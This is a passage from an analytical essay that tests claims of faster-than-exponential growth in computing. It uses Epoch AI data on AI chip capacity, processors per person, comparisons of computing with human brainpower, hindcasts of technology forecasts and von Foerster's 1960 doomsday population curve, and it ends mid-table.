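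A price rise of this kind lowers the curve without changing its long-run slope. If a series ends during the shortage, the price rise looks like a slowdown, and the recovery when prices fall will look like an acceleration. Designers can also respond by using less memory. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported in July that Nvidia was reducing memory on its next platforms to keep shipments on schedule. A measure that counts only arithmetic would not reflect this reduction.

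### Installed AI capacity

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), which is a doubling time of seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, although the headline refers to total capacity.

In the October update, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You gave a lower figure, finding that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate had been roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the data suggested that growth had slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI judged this not statistically significant. The slowing could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded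 sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

The first figure, 3.3, averages over a period that includes the surge of 2023, and the second, 2.5, leaves the surge out, so the drop does not mean that growth slowed between January and October. The same pattern appears in Nvidia's sales alone, so adding more designers to the data in 2024 did not create it. In Epoch AI's January estimates, the power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2022 was only 8 percent above the figure two quarters earlier. It then rose 5.8-fold in a year, and from the end of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 it grew 2.6-fold a year. Growth was close to zero, then extremely fast, then moderately fast, and a log-parabola describes that pattern badly.

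#### Additions and the total

After a surge, the total and the additions can take several years to start growing at the same rate again. The following example uses Epoch AI's rounded rates for additions and an invented starting total of 2.

| Year | Power added | Growth of additions | Total at year end | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6.0-fold | 8 | 4.0-fold |
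| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 23 | 2.9-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 60.5 | 2.6-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 154.3 | 2.5-fold |

After 2023 the additions grow exponentially, yet growth in the total keeps falling until it reaches the same pace. Let k be the growth rate of the total and g the growth rate of the additions. If no chips retire,

dk/dt = k(g − k).

After a surge, k is above g, so a log-parabola fitted to the total will have negative curvature even if the additions keep growing at a constant rate. At the start of a surge, the total bends upward for as long as the additions grow faster than it does.

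A running total also distorts growth if it starts from zero. Epoch AI's database begins in 2022 and leaves out all older chips, so its running total grows too fast in the first years and then appears to slow. Quarterly sales don't have this problem, which is a good reason to fit a curve to them instead.

#### One series, three verdicts

An older Epoch AI series covers only Nvidia chips, but it goes back to 2017 and subtracts some retired chips. Adding up its figures for all chip generations gives the installed computing power in the fourth quarter of each year, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

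| Fourth quarter | Installed power | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.8 | – |
| 2018 | 26 | 9.4-fold |
| 2019 | 54 | 2.1-fold |
| 2020 | 136 | 2.5-fold |
| 2021 | 332 | 2.4-fold |
| 2022 | 852 | 2.6-fold |
| 2023 | 1,423 | 1.7-fold |
| 2024 | 3,904 | 2.7-fold |

Fitting a log-parabola to three stretches of this series gives three different results. The first two fits use the yearly values in the table, and the third uses all nine quarterly values from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024.

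| Period | Curvature c | c divided by its standard error | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | −0.061 | −2.4 | Growth slowed |
| 2018–2024 | −0.006 | −0.5 | Growth was exponential |
| 2022–2024 | +0.24 | 6.8 | Growth sped up |

The first period starts when the series has only a few early chips, so the ninefold growth in 2018 mostly reflects the start of the count. The third starts in a slow year between two generations of chips, Ampere and Hopper, and ends in the middle of the Hopper boom. The ratio for its curvature is by far the highest of the three, but it is far too high because each quarter's total includes all the chips from the quarter before, along with any error in counting them.

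The middle period is the most trustworthy because it leaves out the start of the count and spans more than one generation. Its average growth of 2.3-fold a year also matches the figure Epoch AI gives for the period since 2019. However, it has only seven values, so a fit could easily miss a small change in the growth rate.

Epoch AI's later estimates would make the surge from 2022 to 2023 steeper, because they show lower sales in 2022. The older series adds Ampere chips worth about 370,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2022, while the newer database records about 186,000 for the A100, the main Ampere chip. Some of the gap may come from differences in which chip models the two cover.

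### More spending, better chips or cheaper chips

The computing power sold in a year equals the money spent, divided by the price of a chip and multiplied by the power of a chip. In growth rates:

power sold = spending + power per chip − price per chip.

A surge in spending can therefore bend the total upward on a logarithmic scale even if hardware improves at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Those are growth rates of 1.24 and 0.97. If performance per dollar grew at 0.40 throughout, and revenue had been growing at 0.30 before the boom, the computing power sold would have doubled each year before the boom, then grown 5.1-fold in the boom's first year and 3.9-fold in its second.

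The actual pattern was less regular because hardware progress was not steady. The next table breaks down the growth in Nvidia's AI chip sales using the unit counts, prices and H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January data. Each year runs from October to September and is compared with the previous 12 months.

| Nvidia AI chips | Year to September 2024 | Growth rate | Year to September 2025 | Growth rate |
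|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.4-fold | 1.23 | 1.9-fold | 0.66 |
| Power per chip | 1.13-fold | 0.12 | 1.96-fold | 0.67 |
| Price per chip | 1.10-fold | 0.10 | 1.33-fold | 0.28 |
| Power sold | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 2.8-fold | 1.04 |

In the first year, nearly all of the growth came from spending, and performance per dollar improved by only 3 percent. In the second year, performance per dollar improved by 48 percent, but spending growth slowed enough to outweigh this, so the total computing power sold also grew more slowly. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia was selling about 3 percent fewer AI chips than a year earlier, but their combined computing power was 2.9 times as high.

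Lower prices contributed nothing to the growth, since the average chip price rose in both years. Individual models did get cheaper; for example, Epoch AI's price-performance series lists the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The sales data omit this decline because they use a constant price of $25,000, but the decline is small compared with the increase from switching to Blackwell chips, which cost $37,000 or more.

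The whole market followed the same pattern. Summed by year, Epoch AI's quarterly price-performance data show that, after inflation, spending on AI chips rose 3.1-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, while performance per dollar rose 23 percent in 2024 and 91 percent in 2025. The 2024 spending increase is somewhat overstated because about an eighth of that year's spending went to chips from companies that the data don't cover in 2023. Without those chips, the increase would be about 2.7-fold.

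AI spending can't keep growing at its 2024 pace for long. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and world output is roughly $120 trillion. If AI spending tripled every year, it would pass that figure in a little over four years. At the 1.6-fold growth of 2025, it would take about ten. Unless hardware progress speeds up, growth in total computing power must eventually slow towards the rate at which performance per dollar improves, plus the growth of the economy.

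Some parts of the market are still growing faster than the total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures are compatible with slower growth in the total, because a few companies can take a rising share of the world's chips and put more of them in one place.

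The record for data-centre size also depends heavily on a site's electricity supply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's power capacity since mid-2024. Subtracting the growth rate of power from that of computing leaves 0.36 per year for computing per watt, a doubling time of about 23 months. Here, too, most of the growth comes from building on a larger scale, and less than a third comes from better hardware.

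### Capacity for running AI agents

The estimates of installed AI capacity so far all count arithmetic operations. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li of Epoch AI (November 2026), measures capacity for agentic inference, which is closer to what users get. Inference means running a trained model, and in agentic inference the model works through a task in many steps. The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

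The two rates differ because a chip that runs an agent often waits for data. To produce each new piece of text, it reads the model's parameters and a record of the work so far from memory, and large models also have to pass data between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If newer chips improve more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, capacity on this index rises faster than the count of operations.

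Agentic capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold (4.6 divided by 2.6). Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, which is consistent with Li's result. But that figure is for a running total that starts in 2022, so it isn't directly comparable with growth in quarterly sales or with a change over a single year.

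Li's finding is good evidence that counts of operations understated the year's growth in useful capacity. It is not yet evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, because that requires the yearly growth rate to rise and the finding covers only one year. The gain per unit of arithmetic may also shrink once designers have removed the worst delays. Until the index covers more years, the main risk is joining it to older data. Using operations per second up to 2025 and the new index afterwards would add 0.57 to the latest growth rate, more than a bend as large as the one in Moravec's figures would add in a century.

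## Comparing processors with people

World population has more than doubled since the late 1960s, while the world's computing power has grown by many powers of ten. Using United Nations population figures, we can calculate how much each way of comparing the two changes the apparent bend in computing's growth curve.

### Growth per person over time

Dividing any computing series by population subtracts population's growth rate and curvature from those of the series. According to United Nations estimates, population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to about 0.85 percent now. Written as a decimal, the growth rate fell by about 0.0002 a year. Population's curvature is half of that, about −0.0001, so dividing by population adds about 0.0001 to the series' curvature.

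The three-point parabola through Moravec's figures has a curvature of about 0.002 in natural logarithms, some 20 times a curvature of 0.0001. Over 57 years, a curvature of 0.0001 lifts a quantity 38 percent above an exponential that keeps the starting growth rate. The parabola's unrounded curvature of 0.00216 lifts it to about 1,100 times that exponential. If computing had grown at a constant 0.40 a year, slower population growth would have shortened the doubling time of computing per person only from 21.9 months to 21.2.

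The correction for population has the opposite sign over the years that Moravec's chart covers. World population rose from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 2.3 billion in 1940 and 4.45 billion in 1980. Its growth was speeding up, so dividing by population would reduce the curvature by about 0.0001. Over the whole period since 1900, the two effects largely cancel.

Future population trends won't change this much either. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports two forecasts. The United Nations projected in 2024 that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056. Even if population growth falls to zero by 2056, the slowdown adds only about 0.00014 to the curvature of computing per person.

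### When processors came to outnumber people

The date when processors outnumbered people depends almost entirely on what counts as a processor. Any date is also partly an estimate, because nobody has a reliable total. EEJournal (2017) reported that chip makers could give lifetime totals but only vague recent ones, and that they disagreed on what a 16-bit microcontroller was.

On a broad definition that includes the microcontrollers in appliances and cars, processors probably overtook people in number in the first half of the 1990s. Dataquest's *Worldwide Microcontroller Analysis* (1987) shows yearly microcontroller shipments rising from 169 million in 1981 to 464 million in 1986. Turley's *The Two Percent Solution* (2002) reports sales of more than 3 billion 8-bit processors a year, over half of all processors sold. It also gives revenue of almost $50 billion and an average price of just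 over $6, which implies sales of about 8 billion processors. Annual sales of 6 to 8 billion are therefore a reasonable estimate for 2002, or about one processor for each of the world's 6.3 billion people.

If shipments grew steadily from 464 million in 1986 to 7 billion in 2002, their growth rate g was 0.17. If each chip works for L years, the number in use is

yearly shipments × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g.

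If processors last five years, the number in use is 3.4 times yearly shipments and passes world population in about 1994. If they last ten years, the date moves to about 1992, and if three, to about 1996. Uncertainty about the 2002 total matters less, since using 6 or 8 billion instead of 7 billion shifts these dates by less than a year.

A narrower definition counts only devices that people use as computers or phones. The web page *Embedded Computers* lists yearly shipments of phones, personal computers, servers, tablets and handheld organisers. Total shipments rose from about 590 million in 2002 to 1.53 billion in 2009. Shipments from 2005 to 2009 totalled 6.7 billion, slightly less than the population of about 7 billion, so if each device lasts five years, these devices first outnumbered people in 2010. If each lasts four years, this happened in the early 2010s.

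Under the narrowest definition, which counts only personal computers and servers, processors have never outnumbered people. In the six years up to 2009, 1.5 billion of these machines were shipped, about one for every five people. If each machine lasts six years, matching today's population would take about 1.4 billion new ones a year, more than four times the number shipped in 2009.

The point at which processors outnumber people depends on the level of the growth curve, not on its slope or bend. The counts give little sign that growth is faster than exponential. Shipments in the narrower group grew at a rate of 0.18 a year from 2002 to 2005 and 0.07 from 2006 to 2009, although the later period includes a recession. EEJournal put the running total of Arm-based chips at 86 billion in early 2017, or 11 per person. Arm's current total is more than 375 billion, or about 45 per person. The running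 total therefore grew at about 0.15 a year, slightly below the 0.17 estimated for all processor shipments between 1986 and 2002. Arm also won business from other designs after 2017, so the total number of processors probably grew more slowly than the number of Arm chips.

The yearly numbers are also erratic. Dataquest's *Worldwide Microcontroller Executive Summary* (1986) reports that microcontroller shipments fell 5 percent in 1985, and the following year they rose 36 percent. With swings this large, a slight departure from exponential growth would take decades to detect.

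### A parabola fitted to computing power per person

No published study appears to have fitted a parabola to the ratio of computing power to population, although the data to do so exist. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated the installed capacity of all general-purpose computers, including personal computers, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. A mailing-list post, *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight* (Leitl, 2011), reproduces the paper's text with totals for four years. The table divides those totals by United Nations population estimates.

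| Year | Population (billions) | Total MIPS | MIPS per person | Growth rate per person since previous value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.96 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 0.060 | – |
| 1993 | 5.59 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 2000 | 6.17 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 47 | 0.58 |
| 2007 | 6.76 | 6.4 × 10¹² | 950 | 0.43 |

Over the whole period, total capacity grew by 61 percent a year, doubling about every 17.5 months, while capacity per person grew by 58 percent a year, doubling about every 18 months.

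With s counted in years from the middle of 1996, the least-squares parabola for MIPS per person is

ln y = 1.78 + 0.472s + 0.0022s².

The curvature is positive but only 0.4 times its standard error of 0.0060, so these data give no evidence that growth per person was faster than exponential. The curvature is almost the same as in the Moravec example, but this is a coincidence. Without dividing by population, it would be 0.0021.

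The four values can't rule out faster-than-exponential growth either, because they leave only one spare data point for estimating the size of the errors. That estimate is so unreliable that the curvature would have to be 12.7 times its standard error to count as statistically significant, instead of the usual 2. With this much scatter, the curvature would have to be about 0.076, which means a growth rate that rises by 0.15 every year. Any plausible acceleration in computing would be too small for this test to detect.

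The spare point does show that the parabola fits poorly. The actual value is about a third below the curve in 1993 and nearly half above it in 2000, because growth sped up in the 1990s and then slowed, while a parabola can bend only one way. Its curvature is +0.016 when fitted to only the first three values and −0.011 when fitted to only the last three.

For four evenly spaced values, the least-squares curvature has a simple form. With gaps of seven years, it is

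c = (growth rate in the last period − growth rate in the first period) / 28.

Growth in the middle period, the fastest in the series, does not affect the fit, so the conclusion depends entirely on the difference between 0.43 and 0.37.

Yearly estimates by Hilbert and López confirm this pattern. Hilbert and López divide each year's capacity by the sum of all earlier years' capacity since 1977, which gives the yearly growth rate when growth is steady. This ratio stayed near 40 percent until the early 1990s, peaked at 88 percent in 1998 and then fell to about 60 percent. Part of the surge came from a shift from pocket calculators, which supplied 41 percent of general-purpose capacity in 1986, to personal computers, which supplied 86 percent in 2000.

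#### Including embedded chips

The result looks different when the total includes chips that do one job inside another device. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, added microcontrollers, signal processors and graphics processors. Dividing their combined totals by population gives 0.15, 4.0, 290 and 29,000 MIPS per person for the same four years. The growth rate rises from 0.47 to 0.61 and then to 0.66. The fitted curvature is 0.0066, or 4.4 times its standard error, and this ratio is still well below 12.7. If growth were exactly exponential and the errors independent, a ratio at least this large would occur about one time in seven.

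The upward bend may be real, but it looks temporary. Microcontrollers provided 90 percent of the embedded capacity in the 1986 sample, and graphics processors provided 97 percent in 2007. The shift from one to the other bends the total upward only until it is complete, and by 2007 it nearly was. Hilbert and López also say their inventory of embedded chips is incomplete, because they mainly wanted to show that these chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers.

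AI Impacts (2016) estimated that the world's computing hardware could perform between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2015, which implies growth of only 0 to 25 percent a year since 2007. Adding the top of that range, about 200,000 MIPS per person, to the four-value series changes the fitted curvature from +0.0066 to −0.006. Because one added value can reverse the sign, the upward bend in the four-value series is weak evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. The five-value fit isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, because it combines estimates made by different methods, and AI Impacts suggests that Hilbert and López may have overestimated the 2007 total.

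#### Counting devices instead of computing power

The actual number of processors per person grew far more slowly. Hilbert separated the growth in capacity due to more devices from the growth due to better devices. The number of general-purpose devices grew by 8 percent a year, and the number of embedded devices by 14 percent. The study's text gives these rates as 61 and 86 percent, but its main table shows that those are growth rates of capacity. The next table converts the figures for each period into growth rates per person and applies the same formula for curvature.

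| Quantity per person | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing power | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.43 | +0.0022 |
| Computing power including embedded chips | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | +0.0066 |
| Number of general-purpose devices | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.0008 |
| Number of embedded devices | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.0014 |

Because embedded devices far outnumber other processors, the curve for the number of processors per person probably bent slightly downward, while the curve for computing power per person bent upward. With only one more data point than the fit needs, none of the four curvatures is statistically significant. Rounding to whole percentages also makes the figures for device numbers less precise.

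### Plotting computing against population

The slope on a log-log plot of computing against population is the ratio of their growth rates. If computing has grown at a constant 0.40 a year, the slope has risen from 20 in the late 1960s (0.40/0.020) to 47 now (0.40/0.0085) because population growth has slowed.

The following table applies the same invented growth to actual population figures. Computing multiplies by 55 in every decade.

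| Decade | Population at start (billions) | Population at end (billions) | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 3.70 | 4.45 | 22 |
| 1980–1990 | 4.45 | 5.33 | 22 |
| 1990–2000 | 5.33 | 6.17 | 27 |
| 2000–2010 | 6.17 | 7.02 | 31 |
| 2010–2020 | 7.02 | 7.89 | 34 |

A parabola fitted to these points would bend strongly upward, with small residuals and a high R². The bend comes from demography, so more data on computers would not remove it.

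The general rule follows from differentiating the slope. Let g be the growth rate of computing, n that of population, and g′ and n′ their yearly changes. The second derivative on this plot is

(g′n − gn′) / n³.

While population is growing, the curve bends upward whenever g′/g is greater than n′/n. This can happen even when computing growth slows, as long as it falls by a smaller percentage than population growth. Population growth has fallen by more than half since the late 1960s, so the growth rate of computing could have dropped from 0.40 to 0.18 over the same years and the slope would still have risen.

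The plot becomes unusable when population peaks. As n approaches zero, the slope goes to infinity, and afterwards the curve turns back on itself, giving two levels of computing for the same population. On the forecasts above, this would happen in 2056 or in the mid-2080s. A hyperbola fitted to such a plot could then appear to predict infinite computing at a population of 9 or 10 billion, only because births had fallen to the number of deaths.

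Hilbert's plot of the world's data storage against the number of storage devices shows this effect, with devices in place of people. From 1986 to 1993, capacity grew by 29 percent a year and the number of devices by 8 percent, so the slope was 3.3. From 2000 to 2007, capacity grew by 28 percent a year, but the number of devices fell by 0.3 percent a year because people already had more than 20 each. The slope became −83, although storage was growing at almost the same rate.

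Saying that one thing grows some number of times as fast as another has the same weakness. Hilbert and López calculated that general-purpose computing grew ten times as fast as the world economy, by 61 percent a year against 6 percent. If the economy had grown by 3 percent a year, the multiple would have been 20, with no change in computing. Plotting computing against time, with or without dividing by population, is a better way to find out whether its growth has sped up.

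Plotting computing against population makes sense if the question is instead whether more people cause more computing, for example because there are more inventors and customers. World data are a poor way to answer that question, because population and computing both rose throughout the period, as did many other things, and there is only one world to observe.

### Total brainpower and total computer power

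People who compare computing with population usually care about thinking rather than the number of devices. In a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list, Hal Finney suggested comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. The discussion was about a claim by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that machines smarter than people would bring extremely rapid change.

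Hanson had raised two objections to the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. First, progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, although no processor had become any faster until a century ago. Second, computers had become vastly faster in the past century without much increase in the pace of progress. Finney replied that the total power of computers might have been too small to matter yet. If it kept growing with Moore's law and the economy, computers would make up most of the combined processing power of people and computers within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as those of people, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow by a factor of thousands, then millions and eventually billions.

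Hanson granted most of this for the sake of argument but pointed out that it gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The algebra supports Hanson. Let B be total brainpower, which is nearly constant, and let C be total computer power, growing at rate g. The growth rate of the combined total B + C is

g × C / (B + C).

The combined total's growth rate rises from almost zero to g, the computers' own growth rate, as computers come to make up most of the total. During this changeover, the total grows faster than exponentially. With a two-year doubling time, the computers' share would take about 26 years to go from 1 percent to 99 percent. The total would then double every two years. It would grow faster than that only if computers sped up their own improvement, which Finney's ratio doesn't measure.

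The comparison treats total brainpower as the number of people multiplied by a constant. Hilbert and López defend this assumption by arguing that evolution is slow and that people probably think and speak about as much as they did in earlier decades. The constant is very uncertain, so the next table multiplies three estimates of it by the number of people and compares the results with the AI chips of January 2026. The chips' combined power of 15 million H100-equivalents is about 3 × 10²² operations a second at 8-bit precision. Kurzweil's total of 10²⁶ calculations a second is 10¹⁶ for each of 10 billion people, and the other two rows use today's population of 8.3 billion.

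| Estimate | Per brain, per second | All people, per second | AI chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions | 8 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ | 0.03% |
| Hilbert and López | 10¹⁷ nerve impulses | 8 × 10²⁶ | 0.004% |

The totals differ by a factor of 1,000. If computing per person grows at a continuous rate of 0.46 a year, the average from 1986 to 2007, that difference shifts the date when computers match humanity by 15 years. The choice of total doesn't affect the bend in the growth curve, just as a change of units wouldn't.

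The units don't match either. Hilbert and López estimate the maximum number of nerve impulses in a brain, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and up to 1,000 impulses a second. They treat one impulse as equal to one computer instruction. By that measure, the world's general-purpose computers matched one brain in 1999 and 64 brains in 2007. But nobody has shown that an instruction and an impulse do the same amount of useful work.

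Most of the installed capacity also stands idle. Hilbert and López estimated that people used general-purpose computers for only 6 to 9 percent of the time, weighted by capacity, and even then the processors rarely ran at full speed. If the rate of use stayed constant, it would affect the level of the ratio but not its growth rate. A shift from home computers to data-centre machines that run day and night would make the amount of computing done grow faster than installed capacity for a while.

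### Chips as a measure of AI labour

The basic objection to counting processors per person is that a chip is not equivalent to a person. Turley noted that the average new car of 2002 contained a dozen microprocessors and that BMW's 7 Series contained more than 65. A simple count would treat the chips in that BMW as equivalent to more than 65 people, but they adjust windows and brakes and cannot take over a person's work.

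Adding up computing power instead of counting chips accounts for the difference between a window controller and an AI chip, but it doesn't measure what the software can do. Finney's argument depended on computers having problem-solving methods as good as people's, and the ratio of computer power to brainpower would be the same whether or not computers had such methods.

Dividing by people also assumes that people and computers are separate. In *Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) quotes and disputes a passage that gives the planet's computing power as operations per second times the number of humans, and describes chips as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan objected that chip designers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so each generation of chips helped them design the next. A person gets more done with a good computer than without one, which a fixed amount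 of brainpower per person leaves out.

For work that AI systems can do by themselves, a better ratio is the amount of that work the world's chips can support divided by the number of people who do the same work. Li's estimate of capacity for agentic inference, which grew 4.6-fold in a year, is a step towards measuring the numerator. If we assume the number of human researchers grew by 4 percent that year, capacity per researcher grew 4.4-fold. It would have grown 4.6-fold if the number of researchers had stayed the same, so the choice of denominator again makes little difference.

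However, the same figures are unstable when expressed as a multiple. Agentic capacity grew 90 times as fast as the number of researchers if that number rose by 4 percent, and 180 times as fast if it rose by 2 percent. Capacity is only an upper limit on AI labour, because agents that fail at a task or need a person to check their work use up capacity without replacing a researcher. A better model can also do more research with the same chips.

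## Checking old forecasts against what happened

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. A hindcast tests for this by fitting the curve only to data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what followed.

### Running a hindcast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a past date, called the origin, and hide every later value.
2. Fit the curve to the values that remain.
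3. Extend the curve past the origin by a chosen number of years, called the horizon.
4. Compare the forecast with the hidden value and record the error as ln(forecast / actual), so that a forecast twice too high counts the same as one twice too low.
5. Move the origin forward, repeat, and average the sizes of the errors separately for each horizon.

Whoever runs the test must also choose the type of curve without using the hidden data. Someone who tries a parabola because they know growth later sped up makes the test slightly unfair.

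Nordhaus's rates for the fall in the cost of computing after 1945 allow a small test of forecasts on past data. Setting performance per dollar to 1 in 1945 and compounding the rates in sequence gives a value for every fifth year up to 2005. Its natural logarithm is 8.8 in 1965, 14.6 in 1985 and 28.1 in 2005. Starting a forecast every five years from 1965 to 2000 gives eight forecasts 5 years ahead, seven 10 years ahead and five 20 years ahead. The table gives the typical error as a factor.

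| Method | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, least squares | 4.7 | 8.0 | 14 |
| Average growth since 1945, starting from the latest value | 2.6 | 6.5 | 21 |
| Log-parabola, least squares | 3.7 | 12 | 120 |

The parabola came closer than the least-squares line in 12 of the 20 forecasts, but its worst misses were enormous. By 1985 progress had been slowing for decades, so a parabola fitted that year bends downward and puts the peak in performance per dollar at about 2015. Its forecast for 2005 is too low by a factor of 31,000, compared with 150 for the straight line. Every parabola fitted from 1965 to 1990 bends downward, so none of those fitted before 1985 predicted the speed-up that followed.

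Adding older data produces the opposite error. A parabola fitted in 1965 to data from 1905 onward includes the nearly flat period before the war, so it bends sharply upward, and its forecast for 1985 is about 90 times too high. If the 1965 fit uses only post-war data, the forecast is ten times too high.

This small test shows how forecasts from a parabola can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. Nordhaus calculated the growth rates with hindsight and averaged them over decades, which removes the yearly noise that a real forecaster faces. The forecasts also overlap, and most of the large errors come from the speed-up of 1985.

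### Hindcasts of many technologies

Results pooled from many technologies depend less on any single event. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used yearly costs and production figures for 62 products, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. For each starting year, they fitted six proposed laws to the earlier data and forecast the cost in later years. One was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, in which each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The rest used yearly production, a one-year lag or a combination of two factors.

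Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so the technology being forecast matters more than the choice of law.

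None of the six laws was a log-parabola, so the closest evidence comes from laws with an extra constant. Nordhaus's law, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another law, which combined cumulative and yearly production, did worse than Wright's at long horizons, which they attributed to its extra constant. A log-parabola has the same weakness, and its extra term grows with the square of the horizon.

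In the pooled data, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecast horizon. For example, the study's forecast for solar electricity, based on data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of about 2 for 2020 and about 5 for 2030.

*How predictable is technological progress?*, by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, examined Moore's law alone in more depth. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each forecast, they took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it from the latest cost. Repeating this from every possible starting point gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 covered 20 years or less.

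If each year's growth varies independently around a constant average, the variance of the logarithmic forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the horizon and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the average. New shocks produce the first term, and an error in the estimated growth rate produces the second. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large, which is why Farmer and Lafond added the carry-over of shocks described earlier.

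For transistors, they estimated that cost fell at a rate of 0.50 a year and that K was 0.24. With 37 past changes and their preferred carry-over, one standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of 2.1 at 5 years, 3.2 at 10 years and 6.1 at 20 years. These errors are modest compared with the fall in cost, which would be about 22,000-fold over 20 years at that rate.

They are still large enough to hide a mild bend. Suppose growth bends as much as Moravec's three-point parabola, with c = 0.00216, while a forecaster extends the average growth of the past m years. The logarithm of the actual value will exceed the forecast by

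cτ(τ + m).

With m = 37 and a horizon of 20 years, the gap in natural logs is 2.5, so the forecast would be about 12 times too low. For transistors, a miss of that size is only 1.4 standard deviations. A single failed forecast therefore can't show that growth is faster than exponential, but a long run of forecasts that were all too low would be good evidence.

Farmer and Lafond found that beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, whereas rising growth rates would have made it faster. Forecasts also improved when they used up to 16 past changes instead of 4, as expected if growth rates stayed fairly constant. Both results are evidence against faster-than-exponential growth as a general rule for technology. They are weaker evidence about computing, because only a handful of the 53 technologies were computer hardware and the series were short. Farmer and Lafond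 suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from a faster-than-exponential curve was about people, and its date has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with a hyperbola:

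N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was 7 percent. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026 and would have been Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says that the exact day was a joke and that the original paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way.

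#### Why more people could mean faster growth

Population grows at the rate dN/dt = aN, where a is births minus deaths per person. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Models of fruit flies and bacteria usually let a fall as N rises, because crowding brings hunger and competition. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population becomes better at protecting itself from nature. They therefore let a rise with N:

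a = a₀N^(1/k).

Solving the equation gives N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, so the population N approaches infinity as t approaches t₀. The fitted value of k is 0.99, which makes the yearly increase in population nearly proportional to N². The doubling time is therefore always about half the time left before t₀.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes the mechanism as a loop in which more people invent more technology, which allows the land to support more people. Kurzweil's and Moravec's models of computing have a similar loop, with knowledge in place of technology and computers in place of people.

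#### Formula and fact

The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages over the previous ten years.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
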